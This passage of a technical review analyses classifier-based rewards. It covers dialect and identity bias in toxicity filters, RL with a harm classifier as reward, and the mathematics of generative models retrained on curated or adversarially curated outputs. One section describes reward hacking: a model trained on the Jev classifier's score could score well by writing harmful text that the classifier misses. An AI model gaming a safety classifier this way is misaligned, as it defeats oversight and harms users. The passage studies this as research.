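Real classifiers raise more false alarms on some subjects and dialects than on others, whereas the calculation with the invented classifier treats all harmless texts alike. Among the texts that scored above 0.5 in the DeepMind study, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of those from the original model and 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest data filter. One of the researchers read 50 of these texts at random and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and the rest unclear.

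Filtering also made the model worse at predicting text. The researchers measured this by its loss, which is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually come next (lower is better). The most strictly filtered model had about the same loss as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Loss increased more for text about female actors than male actors, and more for tweets in African American English than in white-aligned English. Among the ethnic groups tested, it increased most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best.

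Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern with GPT-2. Steering with PPLM multiplied perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Part of the increase probably came from applying classifiers trained on news-site comments to tweets, but that would not explain why the increase differed so much between the two groups. When they increased the strength of detoxification with another steering method, GeDi, perplexity on African American English rose from about 3 times that on white-aligned English to almost 400 times.

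It is hard to tell from a ratio of 400 how the text reads, so the researchers also had crowdworkers compare continuations from detoxified models with continuations from the original. The crowdworkers rated the detoxified models less toxic. They also rated them less fluent, except for one that the researchers had only trained further on non-toxic text. Quality was consistently lower when the prompt was in African American English. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often with those prompts as with white-aligned prompts.

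The researchers trace the bias to the classifiers' training data. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments target minorities, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and the names of minority groups with toxicity. Any method of lowering the classifier's score therefore favors text that avoids both.

Classifier scores can also differ between dialects where human raters see no clear difference. When the strictly filtered model was prompted with tweets, Perspective rated continuations as toxic for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% in white-aligned English. Human raters gave the two sets average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 texts each.

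Loss can also hide bias. Welbl and colleagues prove that an output filter that accepts every text of n tokens with probability at least ε raises the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n. For 100 tokens and ε = 1%, this limit is 0.046, compared with a loss of about 2.4 for the original model. A filter that rejected 99% of texts about women would therefore barely raise the loss.

Dialect bias also appears in models that learn from people's preferences. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 such models and found them, on average, 4 percentage points less accurate on texts machine-translated into African American English than on the mainstream versions. All 17 scored the mainstream versions higher than the translations. Results were mixed on pairs written by people, and most models scored the African American English versions slightly higher, so unnatural translations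 may explain part of the effect.

### Safety classifiers as rewards

The older Perspective results are now hard to reproduce. Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change, and Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which rescoring RealToxicityPrompts with a later version reduced the number of prompts classed as toxic by 49%. The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) still measures how often at least one of 25 continuations scores above 0.5, but now uses Detoxify, an open classifier trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions.

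Some newer work checks classifiers only against other classifiers. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) trains language models with a hate-speech classifier as the reward, and reports that its best methods beat standard PPO according to that classifier and three others. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one classifier's quirks, though two of the four were trained on the same collection of Jigsaw comments and so are not independent of each other.

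In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models with Jev, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability, π_harm(x), that a response helps someone cause harm. For harmful prompts, the reward was 1 − π_harm(x). Before training, they compared Jev with human labels. Jev classified 30 of 267 harmful responses as harmless with at least 93% confidence, but never classified a harmless response as harmful with that much confidence. A model trained on this reward could therefore score highly by writing the kind of harmful text that Jev misses.

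Lee and colleagues scored the responses with a second classifier, Qwen3Guard, to check for harm that Jev had missed. In the main run, harmful responses that Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. These misses fell in all 11 runs with this reward, although in most runs the harm that Jev could detect fell faster. When the researchers replaced the probability with a hard label (1 if π_harm(x) was below 0.5, otherwise 0), the misses increased by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. Results on a standard benchmark of harmful requests still improved in both.

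Two annotators labelled 200 responses from the end of training. Of the responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged, only 13.3% received a final human label of "harmful" (margin of error 5% to 23%). As in the DeepMind result, most of the second classifier's remaining flags looked like false alarms to people. But the annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, and they never both independently called one of Jev's confident passes harmful. They also labelled nothing from the start of training, so the reported fall in misses depends on Qwen3Guard's flags, which may have become less reliable as harmful text grew rarer.

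All these raters judged toxicity or harm, which is only part of what people care about in a text. When Lee and colleagues trained models on Jev's probability alone, the models became less helpful on ordinary requests, as judged by another language model. A model can also lower a text's toxicity score by rewriting more of it than people would like. *Text Detoxification* (2025) reports models whose rewrites of toxic sentences score higher than human-written ones on automatic metrics, but those metrics don't measure which rewrites readers would prefer.

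In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (Park, 2026), 31 people compared two rewrites of each of 60 offensive texts. A language model wrote one version freely and the other with instructions to change only the offensive words. The free version won on 39 texts and the restricted one on 15. The free version won 26 to 1 on the 30 texts that Park classed as mild, but the restricted version won 14 to 13 on the 30 strong ones. The most common reason for choosing the free version was that the other left too much harm in place, and the most common reason for choosing the restricted version was that the other changed too much. On the half of the texts that Park also scored automatically, Perspective measured a larger average reduction in toxicity for the free versions. The restricted version won 23% of these pairs when judged by that reduction alone and 87% when judged only by similarity to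 the original.

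## Class probability and confidence as preference on CIFAR-10

Welbl and colleagues checked toxicity scores against people's ratings of the same texts. Ferbach and colleagues did not compare their airplane and confidence rewards with human ratings. Their theorems don't require this comparison, but their suggestion about a filtered internet depends on whether people like the images that a classifier labels with high confidence.

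### One round of curation

Suppose users see K images drawn at random from a model and pick one by the choice rule. If the next model reproduces the picks exactly, its distribution is

p_next(x) = p_now(x) · H(x)

where H(x) is the average, over random sets of K − 1 rivals from the same model, of

K · e^r(x) / [e^r(x) + e^r(x_1) + … + e^r(x_(K−1))]

Without the factor K, the fraction is the probability that x beats its rivals. K appears because x could take any of the K places in the set. If all images have the same reward, each wins with probability 1/K, so H is 1 and each image's share stays the same. An image that nearly always wins has an H close to K, the upper limit. So one round can at most double an image's share when users choose from pairs, and at most quadruple it when they choose from sets of four.

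With a very large K, the luck of the draw averages out. The sum in the denominator comes close to K times the model's average e^r, and the update becomes

p_next(x) = p_now(x) · e^r(x) / (average of e^r under p_now)

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Up to a constant, each round multiplies an image's probability by e^r, so t rounds multiply it by e^(t·r). The ideal model under a KL penalty, which Ziegler and colleagues estimated for their sentiment reward, multiplies the starting probability by e^(r/β). The two models are identical when β = 1/t. Ten rounds of picking and retraining thus have the same effect as preference training with β = 0.1, although retraining never gives the model a reward or a rejected image. A researcher who trains with a penalty sets β once, but every extra round of the loop weakens the implied penalty.

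### Where the loop leads without real data

Ferbach and colleagues state their main result in terms of e^r, the weight that the choice rule gives an image. If r_max is the highest reward, then after each round

new average of e^r ≥ old average + [(K − 1)/K] · (variance of e^r) / e^r_max

The case of two images shows why the variance of the weights matters. If the images have weights a and b, the rule picks them with probabilities a/(a + b) and b/(a + b). The expected weight of the pick is (a² + b²)/(a + b), which exceeds the average of a and b by (a − b)²/[2(a + b)]. This gain is zero when the weights are equal and grows as they move apart. The average of (a − b)² over random pairs is twice the variance, and a + b is at most 2e^r_max, which gives the formula for K = 2.

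The average can't exceed the maximum, so the gains must shrink to zero, and so must the variance. The average also can't level off below the maximum, because the share of images close to the maximum never falls, so some variance would remain and the next round would raise the average further.

A further theorem shows that the model converges to the starting distribution restricted to the highest-reward images. H depends on an image only through its reward, so two images with equal rewards keep the same relative frequency in every round, while images with the highest reward gain on all the others. If all airplanes tie for the top reward and the starting model makes twice as many jets as biplanes, the final model does too. The reward stops varying across generated images, but airplanes can still differ in any way that the reward ignores.

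The theorem requires the starting model to produce top-reward images with positive probability. With a real classifier, two airplanes rarely get exactly the same score, so a loop with the airplane reward keeps narrowing towards the airplanes with the highest classifier probability. With γ = 5 and a very large K, the ratio of airplanes with π_0 = 0.99 to those with π_0 = 0.90 grows by a factor of 1.57 per round, or 90 over ten rounds. In one of their toy experiments, Ferbach and colleagues prevented this by giving the same top reward to every point within a distance of 1 from the chosen centre.

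*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the theorems to users whose rewards vary at random. It also shows that without real data the end state is unstable, meaning that a tiny change in the reward can replace it with a completely different one. If airplanes and frogs tie for the top reward, both survive in their starting proportions, but if we raise the reward of frogs by 0.001, only frogs survive. Starting from equal shares, however, frogs need about 4,600 rounds to reach 99%, even with a very large K. The end state is therefore a poor guide to a ten-round experiment when the rewards are nearly tied.

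The theorems also assume a single reward and a single model. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies a loop that alternates between two rewards. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* shows that curation can make a model less aligned with its users in the long run when several models learn from each other's outputs.

### What real data changes

With real data in the mix, the update is s · p_ref(x) + (1 − s) · p_now(x) · H(x). Ferbach and colleagues prove two bounds for a loop that starts from the reference distribution. The first guarantees an improvement over the reference data. In every later round,

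average of e^r ≥ reference average + s²(1 − s) · [(K − 1)/K] · (reference variance of e^r) / e^r_max

The factor s² appears because a share s of the model's outputs always follows the reference data. This preserves at least s² of the original variance, so there are always differences for curation to act on. The factor 1 − s appears because only that share of the training data is curated.

The second bound limits how far the model can move:

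KL divergence from the reference ≤ −ln[1 − λ(K − 1)], if λ < 1/(K − 1)

The condition holds when the real-data share s exceeds 1 − 1/K. Curation multiplies an image's probability by at most K, and mixing in real data multiplies the curated part by 1 − s. If (1 − s)K is below 1, the increases can't compound. With pairs and s = 2/3, the bound is ln 2, or 0.69, and no image becomes more than twice as common as in the reference data. The required share rises as users see more candidates, from more than 75% for sets of four to more than 95% for sets of twenty.

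Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop with curation and real data converges under the same condition on s, which Ferbach and colleagues did not show. The loop then reaches the same end state from any starting point, and small changes in the reward have only small effects. For pairs with s = 2/3, the distance to the end state shrinks by at least a third in each round. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the loop converges for a fixed K and less real data.

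They also solve the case of unlimited candidates, where much less real data is enough. If the model no longer changes from one round to the next, the update gives

p_end(x) = p_ref(x) · s / [1 − (1 − s) · e^r(x)/c]

where c is the average of e^r in the end state itself. An image with exactly that average weight is as common as in the reference data. Images with higher rewards become more common and those with lower rewards less so, but none disappear, because each keeps at least a share s of its original probability.

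### The airplane reward

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes of equal size. Ferbach and colleagues trained a flow model, which learns to turn random noise into images in small steps, on its 50,000 training photographs. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and simulated users kept 2,500 of them. The rewards came from a widely used classifier design, VGG11. Twenty rounds took about 22 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

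The description of the experiment does not give K. In the toy experiments, pairwise choices reduced 10,000 samples to 5,000, so each pair produced one winner. If the CIFAR-10 experiment also kept one winner from each comparison, keeping one image in twenty means K = 20.

The effect of K is easiest to see with an idealised classifier that recognises every image with certainty. Airplanes start at 10%, and with r = 5π_0 they have a reward of 5 and everything else 0. For a very large K, the airplane share after one round is

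0.1 · e^5 / (0.1 · e^5 + 0.9) = 14.84 / 15.74 = 94%

With pairs, even users who always picked an airplane when they saw one would choose airplanes at most 19% of the time, because 81% of pairs contain no airplane.

| Candidates per choice | Airplanes after one round | After two rounds | Rounds needed to pass 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 34% | 6 |
| 4 | 34% | 80% | 3 |
| 20 | 82% | 99.8% | 2 |
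| Very many | 94% | more than 99.9% | 2 |

The arithmetic predicts that airplanes will take over within Ferbach and colleagues' ten rounds for any K of 2 or more, so not knowing K does not undermine their result, but it does make the speed of the takeover meaningless as a finding about users. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports a similar drift towards airplanes and calls them "the most preferred class in CIFAR-10", though the users with that preference are simulated there too.

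Generated images come without labels, so a classifier also had to count the airplanes, presumably the same VGG11. If so, any image it misclassified as an airplane would have both received a high reward and been counted as an airplane. Ferbach and colleagues' quality measures give some reassurance. Precision, which estimates how many generated images resemble real photographs, rose during retraining. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the whole set of generated images with the whole set of real ones, got much worse, but Ferbach and colleagues attribute this mostly to the missing classes, because the FID stopped rising at about the time the airplane share peaked.

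They did not report a CIFAR-10 run that combined the airplane reward with real data. For the idealised classifier and s = 2/3, Zhao and colleagues' formula gives an end state with 40% airplanes when K is very large and 17% with pairs (K = 2). In either case, real data would preserve the other nine classes but would not keep all ten equally common.

### The confidence reward

Ferbach and colleagues ran the loop with the confidence reward for twenty rounds without real data. In three independent runs, confidence rose and class shares became more unequal, following similar curves each time. These trends are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but all three runs apparently used the same classifier, and a different one might have favoured other classes.

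The appendix gives γ = 15 for this experiment, three times the value for airplanes. Its captions write the reward with "arg max", which would make it the class number, but this is probably a slip, since the main text uses the highest probability. The larger γ matters because small differences in confidence compound. Suppose the classifier gives every airplane a confidence of 0.97 and every cat 0.93. With γ = 5, the reward gap is 0.2. For a very large K, the ratio of airplanes to cats grows by a factor of e^0.2, or 1.22, each round and e^2, or 7.4, over ten rounds. The next table shows the ten-round factor for other settings, in a model that starts with equal numbers of airplanes and cats and makes nothing else.

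| Candidates per choice | γ = 5 | γ = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 24 |
| Very many | 7.4 | 403 |

A gap of 0.04 in average confidence can therefore cause anything from a mild imbalance to the near-disappearance of a class, depending on two numbers unrelated to the classifier.

A class's average confidence does not determine the outcome either. Suppose instead that nine in ten cats have a confidence of 0.97, the same as airplanes, and one in ten has 0.57. The average for cats is still 0.93, but the loop quickly eliminates the unclear cats and then selects the rest at the same rate as airplanes. With γ = 5 and a very large K, the ratio of airplanes to cats grows by a factor of only 1.1 in ten rounds, and it never grows much beyond that. What happens to a class depends on how often the model produces images of it that the classifier labels with near certainty. Predicting which classes would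 win therefore requires the full distribution of confidence within each class.

Ferbach and colleagues repeated the experiment with λ = ½, so that two-thirds of each round's training data were real. The class shares stayed roughly even, and average confidence rose for a while before levelling off. They link the even shares to their theorem on the average of e^r, but that theorem doesn't limit how uneven the classes can become. The bound on KL divergence does, but at λ = ½ it covers only pairs (K = 2). If K was 20, neither this bound nor Zhao and colleagues' result for a fixed K applies.

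The formula for unlimited candidates explains the result better. With airplanes at 0.97, cats at 0.93 and γ = 15, airplanes make up more than 99% of the two after ten rounds without real data. With two-thirds real data (s = 2/3), they level off at 57%. Real data helps so much because it returns in every round, which stops the advantage from compounding. It also helps that the reward is mild, as the 40% figure for the airplane reward shows. The experiment therefore supports the claim that two-thirds real data can limit a weak bias. Wei and colleagues describe real data in this work as a "stabilizer", which is fair, although a stable mix of classes can still be unbalanced.

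### From confidence to a filtered internet

Ferbach and colleagues' suggestion about a filtered internet draws partly on their theorems. The confidence experiment adds the more specific idea that a filter which seems neutral between subjects can still crowd some of them out. This would apply to people only if they preferred the images a classifier classifies with high confidence, or had some other preference that favours certain subjects in a similar way.

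They would also have to choose between subjects. In the experiment, the choice can be between an airplane and a cat. On Midjourney, a user who asks for a bathroom sees four bathrooms, and whichever one they pick, the next training set gains a bathroom. In Ferbach and colleagues' account of curation, the user chooses a prompt before the model draws four images, but their CIFAR-10 experiment has no prompts. Choices within a prompt can change what bathrooms look like, but the number of bathrooms depends on what users ask for and how often they keep a result.

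Filters that score a whole collection do compare different subjects. In slides titled *Some Challenges around Retraining Generative Models on Their Own Data*, Bertrand, Ferbach and colleagues give the example of LAION-Aesthetics, a set of web images selected by a reward model trained on the Simulacra Aesthetic Captions ratings. Such a filter could shift the mix of subjects much as the confidence reward did, but towards the subjects its raters liked.

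A high confidence score does not guarantee that people can recognise an image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced unrecognisable images, such as white noise, that good classifiers of the time labelled with 99.99% confidence. But they searched for images that would raise the classifier's score, without requiring them to look natural. A retraining loop only selects from what a model of real photographs already produces, so it is much less likely to arrive at white noise. Ferbach and colleagues found that precision rose more under the confidence reward alone than in their other two experiments, which suggests that the favoured images did look more like photographs. People would still have to confirm this, because precision is also calculated by a neural network.

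On ordinary images, the classifier's confidence says little about how well people do. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) fits a straight line to people's accuracy at different levels of a classifier's confidence:

human accuracy = 0.70 + 0.11 · confidence

When the classifier's confidence rises from 50% to 100%, its accuracy doubles, while human accuracy rises only from about 76% to 81%. The relationship with human accuracy is statistically significant, but most of what makes an image hard for the classifier does not make it hard for people. In *Visual Categorization Across Minds and Models* (2025), twelve people labelled ten CIFAR-10 images. They got every one right, and their average confidence ratings were between 4.4 and 4.9 out of 5, whereas the network's confidence depended on how clear certain small features were. With only ten easy images,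 the human ratings varied too little to show much about how human and machine confidence vary together.

A much larger dataset, CIFAR-10H, allows a better comparison. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The labels show where people disagree. For example, an image might get 30 votes for "deer" and 20 for "horse". The paper reports that standard classifiers "fail to exhibit human-like uncertainty on their own". This is a problem for the confidence reward because two images that people find equally clear can get different rewards.

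The same dataset also provides evidence of a link. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) finds that the images classifiers get wrong tend to be ones people disagree about, and that this tendency grows stronger as classifiers become more accurate. A classifier with 92% accuracy should therefore have trouble with some of the same images as people. But this finding concerns errors, and the confidence reward also distinguishes between images the classifier gets right. More than 80% of the test images have a human uncertainty score below 0.1, so for most of them there is little human uncertainty for the classifier's confidence to reflect.

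Even a perfect measure of recognisability would not measure how much people like an image. The two may be connected through typicality, or how representative an image is of its class. *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification* (2016) argues that classifiers usually get typical images right, while atypical ones tend to lie close to the boundary between two classes, where confidence is low. If people also like typical images, confidence would partly predict their choices, but the paper is about training better classifiers and does not test what people like. People sometimes want atypical images, such as a butterfly going to the bathroom, which is one of Ferbach and colleagues' example prompts.

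Researchers could test part of this without recruiting anyone. Peterson and colleagues found that training a classifier on the CIFAR-10H labels gives it more human-like uncertainty, so researchers could rerun the confidence experiment with such a classifier. If the same classes won, the imbalance would be more likely to come from what people find hard to recognise than from the quirks of VGG11. Testing whether people would choose the clearer images would require showing them pairs of generated images and recording which ones they keep.

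## Class numbers as a ranking of tastes

The airplane and confidence rewards both use a classifier's probabilities. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, used only the hard label. They wanted to know what happens to a retraining loop when some of the people curating it misreport their tastes, for instance because a rival company pays them to. To measure the damage they had to know the users' true tastes, so they invented some. Their users prefer classes with smaller numbers, and on CIFAR-10 the reward is

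r(x) = 10 − I(x)

An image the classifier labels as an airplane (class 0) gets a reward of 10, an automobile (class 1) gets 9, and so on down to 1 for a truck (class 9). On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the reward is 100 − I(x), where I(x) is the class number the classifier assigns to image x.

The classifiers label 92.79% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10 and 72.63% on CIFAR-100. Two models in Chen's public repository *pytorch cifar models* have exactly these accuracies, so the researchers probably downloaded those models instead of training their own.

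### What the ranking assumes

The formula contains four assumptions about users:

- They all share one ranking.
- The steps between neighbouring classes are equal, so users prefer airplanes to automobiles exactly as strongly as ships to trucks.
- They are indifferent within a class. A sharp airplane and a blurry one tie.
- Their order of preference is the dataset's numbering. CIFAR-10 numbers its classes alphabetically: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck. On CIFAR-100, Wei and Zhang's order goes by group and then by class, from beaver (aquatic mammals) to tractor (the second group of vehicles).

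In alphabetical order, automobiles come second and trucks last, so under the choice rule the simulated users pick an automobile over a truck 99.97% of the time. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid people to label the CIFAR-10 training images and found that these labelers mixed up trucks and automobiles about 25–30% of the time, far more often than other classes. People who often can't tell the two apart in such small pictures couldn't prefer one so consistently.

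### What equal steps imply

The 10 in the formula has no effect on choices, because they depend only on differences in reward. Adjacent classes differ by 1, so users pick a class over the next one 73% of the time, and the first over the last more than 99.9% of the time. Because the formula has no γ, the number of classes determines how decisive users are overall. On CIFAR-100, two different classes picked at random are 34 steps apart on average, and the outcome of nearly every choice between classes is almost certain.

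If users choose from very many candidates and the next model reproduces their picks exactly, every round multiplies the ratio of each class to the next by e, or 2.72. Starting from equal shares of ten classes, the airplane share after t rounds is

(1 − e^(−t)) / (1 − e^(−10t))

| Candidates per choice | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 30% | 46% |
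| Very many | 63% | 86% | 95% |

With 100 classes and very many candidates, the first class would also reach 63% after one round, although it starts at only 1%.

### From simulated choices to a reward model

In the airplane experiment, the classifier's reward selected the images directly. Wei and Zhang added a step, because a real platform can see its users' choices but not their rewards. Each round of their loop works like this:

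1. The generative model produces 50,000 images.
2. Simulated users compare pairs of images and choose according to their class numbers.
3. A reward model learns to predict those choices.
4. The reward model selects 25,000 of the 50,000 images to train the next generative model.

The class number therefore never selects an image for training by itself. It only affects selection through what the reward model learns.

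The paper describes the simulated choices in two ways. In the main text, users follow the choice rule, but in the pseudocode for the loop, they always choose the image with the higher reward. Under the choice rule, every class beats the next one 73% of the time, so the reward model can learn that the steps are equal. If the higher reward always wins, the reward model can learn only the order of the classes, as in most of the film-review experiments, and the equal steps matter only when the researchers average the rewards to report their results.

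The reward model also violates the assumption that users have no preference among images of the same class. It scores each image from its visual features, so the loop can keep narrowing towards particular airplanes, as it can with the airplane reward.

### What a wrong label costs

A hard label doesn't show how uncertain the classifier was. If a classifier gives an image a 51% probability of being a ship and a 49% probability of being an airplane, the image gets a reward of 2, and a tiny change in its pixels could raise that to 10.

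How much a mistake matters depends on the gap between the two class numbers, which is unrelated to how similar the objects look. *Drainage* (2025) lists four mistakes that researchers commonly simulate on CIFAR-10: truck to automobile, bird to airplane, deer to horse and cat to dog. The table adds deer to dog as an example of neighbouring numbers. Its last column gives the chance that the image beats a random rival under the choice rule, assuming all classes are equally common.

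| Mistake | Steps apart | Reward, correct → mistaken | Chance of winning, correct → mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer labelled dog | 1 | 6 → 5 | 55% → 45% |
| Cat labelled dog | 2 | 7 → 5 | 65% → 45% |
| Bird labelled airplane | 2 | 8 → 10 | 74% → 90% |
| Deer labelled horse | 3 | 6 → 3 | 55% → 26% |
| Truck labelled automobile | 8 | 1 → 9 | 10% → 83% |

Classifiers do make the serious mistake of labelling trucks as cars. In *Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications*, Bennett and Min (2020) trained six networks on CIFAR-10, and all six tended to confuse cats with dogs and cars with trucks. One of them, VGG16, a deeper version of the VGG11 network that Wei and Zhang used, mislabelled 15.2% of cats but only 3.6% of trucks. It labelled at least 30% of those mislabelled trucks as cars, or about 1% of all trucks.

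Even a 1% error rate can have a large effect. Suppose a classifier labels 1% of trucks as automobiles and 5% of dogs as cats. After one round with very many candidates, there are 31 times as many trucks and 1.3 times as many dogs as there would be with a perfect classifier.

Mistakes that raise an image's reward also last longer than mistakes that lower it. A ship labelled as an airplane survives every round alongside the real airplanes, while an airplane labelled as a ship is soon replaced by other airplanes. If the class-number reward curated the images directly, without real data, the theorem of Ferbach and colleagues implies that the loop would end with all the images the classifier labels as airplanes, correctly or not. *Deep Learning* (2018), an introduction for applied mathematicians, gives an idea of how common these errors could be. About 18% of the images that one of its networks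 labelled as airplanes showed something else, most often birds and ships. VGG11 would probably make fewer such errors, but a count that relied on VGG11's own labels would miss them all.

The reward model could correct some of these mistakes, since it learns from many pairs and correctly labelled trucks lose nearly all of their comparisons. Random mistakes would tend to average out, but a fixed classifier makes the same mistake every time it labels the same image, and it probably makes similar mistakes on similar images. Wei and Zhang built their reward model on features from a pretrained VGG11, apparently the same network that assigned the labels. A truck with the features of an automobile would then get a high score from the reward model too.

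On CIFAR-100, the classifier mislabels more than a quarter of the test images. Ordering the classes by group limits the effect of some of these mistakes, because the five classes in a group have consecutive numbers and confusing them shifts the reward by at most 4. A mistake between groups can shift it by up to 99. When Wei, Zhu and colleagues had people label CIFAR-100 images, using slightly different groups, about 15% of the labels were wrong but in the right group, and about 25% were in the wrong group, though a classifier's mistakes may be distributed differently.

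### What happened in the loop

With faithful curation, the share of airplanes grew over the rounds and the mean reward rose steadily. Wei and Zhang then flipped 20% of the simulated choices, selecting the pairs that would do the most damage, and the drift reversed. The model then produced mostly horses, ships and trucks, the classes users liked least. (The paper's text calls class 9 "frog", but its own list gives "truck".) The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100, where deliberate flips pushed the model towards classes 60 to 99.

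Flipping 20% of the choices at random gave inconsistent results. In one run the mean reward kept rising in the later rounds, and in another it gradually fell. Random flips shouldn't reverse a ranking, because an airplane would still beat a truck in 80% of pairs and an automobile in 64%. The fall was probably due to chance, either in which pairs the researchers sampled or in how the reward model trained on them. The mismatch between the two runs is also a reason not to read much into small differences between single runs.

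Wei and Zhang also compared five methods of choosing which pairs to flip, over a single round:

| Curation | Mean reward after one round |
|---|---|
| Equal classes, for comparison | 5.5 |
| Faithful | 6.36 |
| 20% of pairs deliberately flipped, five methods | 5.47 to 5.65 |

After one round, the flips had mostly prevented an improvement rather than made things worse. The improvement under faithful curation was modest. The mean would have been 7.03 if users had chosen from pairs by the choice rule and the next model had copied their picks exactly, so the reward model and the retrained generator evidently lost some of the preference.

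Flipping a fifth of the pairs can have a large effect if the flipped pairs are those with the widest gaps in reward. When all ten classes are equally common, exactly 20% of random pairs contain classes at least six steps apart. If the higher reward always wins, the winners have a mean reward of 7.15. Flipping just the widest pairs reduces this to 5.75, and no other choice of 20% reduces it further. So in the first round, flipped choices alone could not have pushed the winners' mean below 5.5. The steady fall in later rounds must come at least partly from the reward model, which extends what it learned from the flipped pairs to all 50,000 images, or from the class mix becoming unequal.

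The five methods' mean rewards differ by less than 0.2, too little to rank them from one round each. The mean also doesn't show the mix of classes. A model that made only airplanes and trucks, in equal numbers, would score 5.5, the same as one that made every class equally often. Wei and Zhang noticed that some methods with a low mean reward still left many automobiles, the users' second-favourite class.

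### When misreported preferences still help

Curation by dishonest users does not always work against the honest ones. Let φ be the share of users who misreport, r the true reward and r̃ the reward that the misreporting users act on. For very many candidates and no real data, Wei and Zhang's update rule gives

change in average e^r = (1 − φ) · variance(e^r) / average(e^r) + φ · covariance(e^r, e^r̃) / average(e^r̃)

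The 1 − φ term is the gain from honest users, which is never negative. The φ term comes from misreporting users and has the same sign as the covariance. The covariance is positive if images with high true weights, e^r, also tend to have high reported weights, e^r̃. In that case, the average can't fall in the round, however many users misreport.

The covariance depends on what the model currently produces, so it can change sign. Suppose every user misreports by swapping the top two classes, putting automobiles first and airplanes second. If the model starts by producing all classes equally often, the covariance is positive, and the average e^r triples in the first round, from about 3,500 to 10,500. Automobiles then replace the airplanes too, and the average falls to 8,100, the value of e^r for an automobile.

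A negative covariance removes the guarantee but does not make failure certain. If the misreporting users reverse the whole ranking, the average e^r still rises in the first round as long as fewer than 78% of users misreport. This is because an airplane's weight, e^10, is so large that a few extra airplanes outweigh almost any other change. The mean reward, which Wei and Zhang report in their experiments, falls when more than half of users misreport. With 60% misreporting, it drops from 5.5 to 4.7 while the average e^r nearly doubles, so whether alignment is improving depends on which measure is used.

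Wei and Zhang state the covariance condition for any number of candidates, but it can fail when there are few. Suppose a model makes images A, B and C equally often, with true weights of 10, 1 and 6 and reported weights of 0.01, 1 and 100, and nearly everyone misreports. The covariance is positive. With very many candidates, users nearly always pick C, and the average true weight rises from 5.7 to about 6. With only two candidates, the average instead falls to about 4.8, because B, which honest users like least, beats A almost every time.

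### Which findings need the invented ranking

The formula for the change in average e^r contains no class numbers and applies to any bounded reward. Faithful curation also tends to favour whatever scores highest under any such reward, although the ranking determines that this is airplanes rather than trucks. Wei and Zhang mixed real photographs into the manipulated training data, which brought the class mix closer to the original but not to the users' favourites. They found the same in a toy experiment with points in a plane, where the reward depended on distance. We should expect this whatever users like, because the real data do not reflect their preferences.

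In one experiment in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, the same group later replaced class numbers with colour: one model's users prefer warm-toned images and another's prefer cool-toned ones. A computer can calculate hue from the pixels, so this reward has no label errors. People could plausibly have such a taste, though the researchers still chose it themselves.

The amount of manipulation needed to reverse the drift depends heavily on the tastes the experimenters invent. If users care only about airplanes, as in Ferbach and colleagues' experiment, and all classes are equally common, just 18% of pairs contain an airplane and something else. Flipping 20% of pairs is then enough to reverse every choice that reveals the preference. If users instead like five of the classes equally and dislike the other five, half of all pairs reveal the preference, and the liked class still wins 60%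 of them after the same share of flips. Wei and colleagues later summarised the 2025 result as showing that manipulated curation can pull a loop away from "genuine user preferences". The result shows that this can happen, but a platform would need to measure how its own users choose to know how many hostile curators it could withstand.

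## Several simulated user groups, and learned preference models in place of the classifier

Wei and Zhang's honest users all shared one ranking of the classes. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* gives simulated users two or more conflicting preferences and tests whether their disagreement can prevent collapse in a retraining loop that uses no real data. The researchers ran the loop on CIFAR-10 with classifier rewards and again with learned preference models, so readers can compare the two kinds of reward directly.

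### Two groups taking turns

For each choice, the simulation uses reward r_1 with probability q and r_2 otherwise, then picks one of K candidates by the choice rule. The researchers let q stand either for the size of a user group or for the influence a developer gives to one preference. If users see very many candidates and the next model reproduces their picks exactly, the update is

p_next(x) = p_now(x) · [q · e^r_1(x) / (average of e^r_1) + (1 − q) · e^r_2(x) / (average of e^r_2)]

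The formula divides each group's weights by that group's own average, which protects minorities. Suppose 60% of choices come from users who like airplanes and 40% from users who like frogs, and each group gives its favourite a reward of 5 and everything else 0. If frogs fell to 1% of the output and the rest were airplanes, the frog users would still pick a frog 60% of the time. Since they make 40% of the choices, frogs would recover to 24% in the next round.

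The final mix matches the group sizes only if neither group's picks help the other group's favourites. The researchers call this unintended help leakage. For each group, they define a region of images whose reward is within ε of the group's maximum. Inside group 2's region, r_1 is at least Δ_1 − ε below its own maximum. The leakage factor

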